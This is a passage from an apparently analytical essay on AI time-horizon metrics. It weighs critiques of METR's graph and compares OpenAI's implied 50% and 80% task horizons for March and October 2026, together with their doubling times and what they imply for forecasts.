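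Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, similarly argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to argue that growth graphs can mislead. These objections are strongest against reading a horizon as a number of hours of real work. They are weaker against the trend, because the doubling time can be right even if the level is wrong. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on another benchmark, also notes that a different choice of human comparison could shift the absolute values.

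Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, is therefore more important for forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated charts. OpenAI's figures for March and October give very different answers at the two success rates:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
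| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The fitted slope fell from about 1 to 0.66, so success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The 50% horizon in October falls within the range of OpenAI's two groups, but both 80% horizons are far below that range. The slow growth at 80% could therefore come partly from the shape of the curve. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

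A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real-world horizons is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the real-world horizon would reach any given length about 18 months after the benchmark horizon did. If the real-world horizon doubled only every five months, that delay would grow with each doubling.
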